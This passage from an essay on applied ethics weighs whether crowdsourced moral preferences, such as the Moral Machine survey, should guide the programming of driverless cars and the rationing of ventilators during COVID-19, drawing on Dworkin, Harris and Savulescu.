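This claim avoids most of the objections to the voting system, because an official remains responsible for the decision. But if a government used the survey as a tiebreaker on whether a car may swerve into one person to save two, the results would settle that question rather than just inform the official, and the survey's flaws would matter as much as if it were binding. The team also complains that polls often hide people's reasons. The Moral Machine has nearly the same defect, since its random variations show which features changed people's choices but not why.

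### A survey as a test of ethics

LaCroix objects to using survey averages in place of moral facts in benchmarks. Benchmarks are standard tests that let engineers compare programs. A benchmark for recognising images works because someone has labelled the pictures correctly, but LaCroix argues that moral dilemmas have no correct labels.

LaCroix bases his argument on the purpose of moral dilemmas. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in a 1967 paper about abortion. Because people had strong views about abortion but none about trolleys, she could vary the trolley case and see which change altered their intuitions. Such a comparison, he says, supports only the conditional conclusion that if you have these intuitions, this principle explains them. He worries that a company could call its car ethical because the car scored well on a set of trolley problems.

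LaCroix is right about the label, but he goes too far in saying that dilemmas have no right answers. It is wrong for a car to kill a person to spare a cat, and the Moral Machine included cases like that. Many moral philosophers also treat a widely shared intuition as evidence against a theory that contradicts it. A designer can avoid LaCroix's objection by claiming only that the car does what most people chose, but then needs a separate argument for building such a car.

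Kim, Donaldson and Hooker explain why more survey data can't justify giving public judgments authority. Facts alone don't entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. To get from "most people would save the child" to "the car ought to save the child", a designer needs a premise connecting the two, such as "machines ought to reflect observed human preferences". They reject that premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay because it imitated the people who wrote to it on Twitter, some of whom sent it racist messages.

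Removing race from the questions doesn't solve the problem, because the designers are then making an ethical decision themselves, and the survey records only some of people's preferences.

An advocate of surveys could argue for a narrower premise, that officials ought to give weight to the public's considered judgments where reasonable moral theories conflict. Elections similarly depend on a principle about fair procedures to get from a fact about votes to a conclusion about who ought to govern. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* accepts that facts alone can't establish an "ought", but adds that studying people's intuitions can reveal morally important factors that a theory has missed. The dispute is then about whether the narrower premise is true, which logic alone can't settle.

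### John Harris's attack

Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attributes this line of reasoning to the Moral Machine team:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to see happen.
2. Claim on this basis that people accept the preferences, and persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
3. Treat the public's agreement as a moral licence.
4. Conclude that it is permissible to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them.

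Harris thinks the project fails at every step. In a passage Savulescu quotes, Harris calls it "outrageous in the extreme" that individual preference might decide who dies. He argues that resolving a moral dilemma requires weighing the considerations behind it and giving persuasive reasons for the result, and that counting clicks does neither.

He also cites an English case from 2000 in which the court let surgeons separate conjoined twins although one would die. The court accepted necessity as a defence but said that its judgment applied to that case alone. A rule in a car's software can't be limited to one case, because it is approved in advance for every crash of the same type. That is a reason to demand a better justification for the rule than a court might need to excuse one emergency decision.

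Harris is right that public agreement does not make a choice morally permissible. He attributes the opposite view to the survey team, but the team disclaims it, so his criticism applies better to the voting system. His alternative, relying on moral theory, also has a problem. Savulescu argues that Harris's egalitarianism would require a rescuer to toss a coin to decide whether to save one drowning sailor or five. In a survey by Savulescu's team, about 98% of people chose to save the five.

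Harris could reply that the 98% are mistaken. But a coastguard that let five people drown after a coin toss would have to justify that decision to their families, and citing a theory that most philosophers and almost everyone else reject on this point would not be enough.

### Preferences about other people's lives

Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) contains an objection that applies even if respondents are sincere and well informed. Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, about what people want for themselves, from external preferences, about what others should get. In one of his examples, many healthy citizens want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient, although a black patient needs it more. If officials count those preferences, the black patient can go without it because of other people's contempt.

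Ronald Dworkin argues that a government owes everyone equal concern, and that counting external preferences makes a person's share depend on how much others respect or like them. Almost all the preferences the Moral Machine collected were external, because its visitors were deciding what should happen to someone else. Counting them would give a homeless pedestrian less protection than an executive because strangers thought more highly of executives.

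A defender of surveys could reply that Dworkin was criticising calculations that treat preferences as desires to satisfy, while a moral survey asks for judgments. A juror who votes to convict, for example, is making a judgment rather than expressing a wish about the defendant. The distinction is fair, but researchers can't tell from a click whether a respondent made a judgment or merely disliked someone.

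Another reply is that Dworkin's test would exclude too much, including the view that cars should ignore sex, since that view is also about how other people should fare. Dworkin could answer that a government should treat people equally because it owes them that, however many of them ask for it. His objection therefore still allows a government to do what a majority wants, if it has a justification other than majority support.

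Researchers could also avoid external preferences by asking people to choose a rule for crashes in which they might be any of the victims. But the dispute over NICE's scores showed that people's answers about their own lives are not necessarily safe to apply to others.

### Clicks and votes

On the day the Moral Machine's results appeared, an article in The Conversation argued that democratic decisions require participation, debate and mutual justification, which a website doesn't provide. On this view, a vote can bind the losing side because voters can inform themselves, argue with each other, hold the winners to account and try again. Moral Machine visitors could do none of these things, so their answers lack the authority of a vote.

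An election's authority comes from the institutions around it, including a free press, an opposition, courts and a date for the next election. It doesn't depend on the quality of each ballot, even though voters are often badly informed and a secret ballot requires no reasons from them. Voters also know that they are choosing a government, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine had opened what its designers called a serious game. Nobody who loses under the Moral Machine's results could campaign to reverse them.

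The lack of discussion also limits what people can say. The article describes a car that must take either a 10% chance of killing a child or a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. Someone who compares expected harm would protect the child only if the child's death was more than five times as bad. The website's visitors who spared the child when both deaths were certain did not say whether they thought it was that much worse. A citizens' panel could ask for the risks and discuss them, but the visitors could only choose between two pictures.

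These criticisms apply to a particular kind of survey. A legislature could commission a better one, announce beforehand how it would use the answers, set a date to repeat it, and let courts review the resulting rule. The rule's authority would then come from the legislature rather than from the number of people who answered.

### Whose judgments, and in which country?

Anyone who wants to use public judgments has to decide which public to ask. People who buy driverless cars have a reason to protect passengers at everyone else's expense. Cyclists and patients on a waiting list have more at stake than most people, but two patients who need the same kidney can't both get the rule that favours them. A national survey of adults leaves out children and foreign visitors, whom a car can also hit. A worldwide survey includes more of them, but no world government would answer for the result, and it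 is hard to see why someone in Brazil should help decide how cars behave in Norway.

Citizens have the best claim to make a binding rule, because they can replace the legislators who enact it. The people most at risk have a claim to be heard first, because they may see consequences that others miss. A legislature can respect both claims without adopting the average answer from a crowdsourced survey.

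Countries would also reach different results. Savulescu and colleagues point out that anyone programming the three strongest preferences from the Moral Machine must choose between the strongest worldwide and the strongest locally. In the Eastern cluster, the preference for sparing the young was weaker than the preference for sparing people crossing legally. In the Southern cluster, the preference for sparing people of high status was nearly as strong as that for sparing the young. The Moral Machine team suggests that governments outside Europe survey representative samples of their own people before copying European guidelines.

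Savulescu thinks rules can differ between countries without morality being merely relative, and uses speed limits as an example. The right limit depends on the roads, the traffic and how a society balances safety against freedom and time. But 100 kilometres an hour is wrong in a crowded city centre with school crossings, whatever local people think. By the same reasoning, two countries might give cyclists different amounts of room because one has narrower streets or is more willing to accept delays, but neither could justify giving homeless people less protection by showing that its citizens favour executives.

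### Filtering and discussion

Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019), in *From public preferences to ethical policy*, take a position between following public preferences and ignoring them. They would use preferences only after screening them for bias, and only as far as those preferences match major ethical theories.

Some of this screening is uncontroversial. Researchers can check whether participants understood a question, give them enough time to answer, and see whether the order of the options changes their answers. Removing prejudice is harder because somebody has to decide what counts as prejudice. In the same 1977 book, Dworkin proposed a test under which a supposed moral conviction doesn't count if it rests on prejudice, personal disgust or an implausible factual belief, or if the person is only repeating what others say. The test requires knowing people's reasons, so researchers can't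 apply it using clicks alone.

Deliberation brings out those reasons and lets people revise their views. NICE's Citizens Council, for example, heard evidence and then rejected the age weighting that surveys usually support. But people who have talked to each other no longer judge independently, so the jury theorem can't be used to defend their conclusion. The case for a deliberating panel therefore depends on the quality of its information and reasons, which its organisers influence by choosing the question, the briefing papers and the experts.

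### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues combine surveys, discussion and ethical theory in a procedure they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts an idea of John Rawls's, in which a person compares their judgments about cases with their general principles and revises either until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public:

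1. Researchers collect public judgments and screen out unreliable ones.
2. Where feasible, citizens' juries discuss the issue and identify the values behind the judgments.
3. Policymakers, with ethicists, lawyers and other specialists, compare the judgments with competing moral theories.
4. They recommend a policy, which then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

A judgment gains support when it fits several ethical theories. The policymakers dismiss it if it conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues give no formula for a popular judgment that fits some theories and conflicts with others, though they suggest giving more weight to theories that reflect the public's views. The table shows how they apply the procedure to driverless cars.

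| Public preference | Kantian view | Utilitarian view | Contractualist view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, if equality means equal chances | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Against | For, if they have more good life ahead | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Needs more discussion |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
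| Save non-disabled people | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | May depend on how severe the disability is | Needs more evidence and discussion |

The procedure deals well with preferences based on sex, because it rejects a preference that no theory supports, however popular it is. Its screening step is less convincing. Savulescu and colleagues judge the Moral Machine's data robust, partly because written and pictorial versions of the dilemmas gave the same results. They don't test the data against Bigman and Gray's finding that most people chose to treat people equally when given that option. The screening therefore accepted the forced-choice format, which had probably distorted the answers most.

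They also suggest using what people do to correct what they say. In one survey, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so. Behaviour may predict choices better, but it is not clearly a better guide to what is right. For driverless cars, this correction would replace people's belief that a car should save the most lives with their wish to buy one that protects their own family.

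Like the jury theorem, the comparison with theories has a problem with independence. Utilitarians and contractualists agree about saving more people, but the contractualist in this procedure is a self-interested person who doesn't know which victim they will be. Such a person will usually choose whatever gives the best average result. Savulescu and colleagues themselves cite research in which choices made this way closely matched utilitarian ones. The agreement between the two theories therefore adds less support than it seems to. A panel that began with two egalitarian theories and one utilitarian theory might also reach a different verdict.

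### Allocating ventilators

*An ethical algorithm for rationing life sustaining treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Savulescu, Vergano and colleagues, 2020) proposed a decision procedure for hospitals that might run out of ventilators. Doctors first ask what patients want and give less intensive treatment to those who can wait. If there are enough ventilators for the rest, everyone with equal need gets equal treatment.

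If there are too few, doctors try to save the most lives. They rank patients by

adjusted ratio = chance of survival ÷ (predicted days of treatment ÷ average days of treatment)

A patient with a 50% chance of survival who needs ten days when the average is five has a ratio of 25%. Dividing by the average doesn't change the order of patients, so the formula ranks them by expected survivors per day of ventilator use. Suppose a hospital has two ventilators, an average stay of ten days and these five invented patients.

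| Patient | Chance of survival (%) | Days needed | Adjusted ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, 45 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Student, 24 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Nurse, 58, infected at work | 48 | 8 | 60 |
| Retired teacher, 71 | 72 | 12 | 60 |
| Farmer, 66 | 15 | 20 | 7.5 |

The accountant gets the first ventilator, and the farmer gets ward or palliative care. The nurse, the student and the teacher tie. Savulescu and colleagues leave the choice of tie-breaking rule to each society and regard several rules as defensible. A lottery gives each of the three an equal chance. Priority for health workers favours the nurse, while priority for the young, or for the most expected years of life, favours the student. A hospital could also offer a time-limited trial of treatment and withdraw it if the patient did not improve. None of these rules guarantees the teacher the ventilator, although the teacher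 is the most likely of the three to survive.

The algorithm's main advantage is that it makes these value choices visible. A society that disagrees with a step can remove it or move it. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* (Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson, 2020) shows how a utilitarian might fill in the optional part. Under severe pressure, a health system might ventilate only patients whom it expected to live at least five years with a normal quality of life. This rule would exclude some disabled people who were as likely to survive as anyone else, and American disability law would probably forbid it.

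Even the supposedly universal step depends on contested choices. Savulescu, Vergano and colleagues compare six sets of guidelines, all of which consider the chance of survival but none of which considers how long treatment will last, although duration can change which patients have priority. In the example, considering only the chance of survival would give the second ventilator to the teacher.

The evidence that the public supports counting duration is also less direct than the sailors case suggests. Choosing the nurse over the teacher saves more lives only if another patient will need the ventilator four days sooner. Savulescu reports that people in his team's surveys preferred patients who would use a resource for less time, so counting duration has some public support, but not the 98% support for rescuing five sailors before one.

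### Who does the filtering?

Savulescu says his team made saving the most lives mandatory because it was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine data and seemed the least controversial. He also says the algorithm was not an attempt to bring public values and ethical theories into coherence. It therefore illustrates how to order several values but does not fully test collective reflective equilibrium.

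The authors relied on their own judgment for much of the decision about which public preferences to use. Across the team's surveys, people preferred patients who were more likely to survive, and they also preferred non-disabled patients to disabled ones. The algorithm makes the first preference compulsory but does not adopt the second as a general rule. Treating the two preferences differently is defensible, but the public's answers don't explain why the algorithm does so.

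A small survey of specialists suggests that a panel of doctors might discard a preference that a panel of citizens would keep. In *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Dao, Savulescu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 48 specialists, mostly intensive-care doctors, who work with machines that take over from a patient's heart or lungs. Most thought age mattered because it affects whether patients survive and for how long. They did not generally agree that older patients should get lower priority because they have already lived longer. Members of the public in Savulescu's ventilator survey, however, favoured the younger patient even when both patients would gain the same number of years.

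Every survey excludes some considerations, whether or not its designers say so. The Moral Machine's designers left out race and nationality from the start. In Germany and the United States, legislators and regulators have already ruled out some of the preferences that a survey might find. Their exclusions have an advantage over a research team's because people can read the law, challenge it in court and vote for someone who promises to change it.

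An expert filter that looks purely medical can contain a judgment about whose life matters. In March 2020, NICE advised hospitals to consider frailty when deciding who should receive intensive care. *Triage in the Covid 19 Pandemic* (2020) explains that the frailty scale gave significant weight to whether patients needed help with everyday activities. A disabled person could therefore lose the chance of a ventilator mainly because they needed a carer, even if they were likely to survive. Civil society organisations objected, and NICE exempted younger people and people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism from the frailty score. People who could lose out under such a filter, and the groups that speak for them, need a chance to challenge it before hospitals use it.
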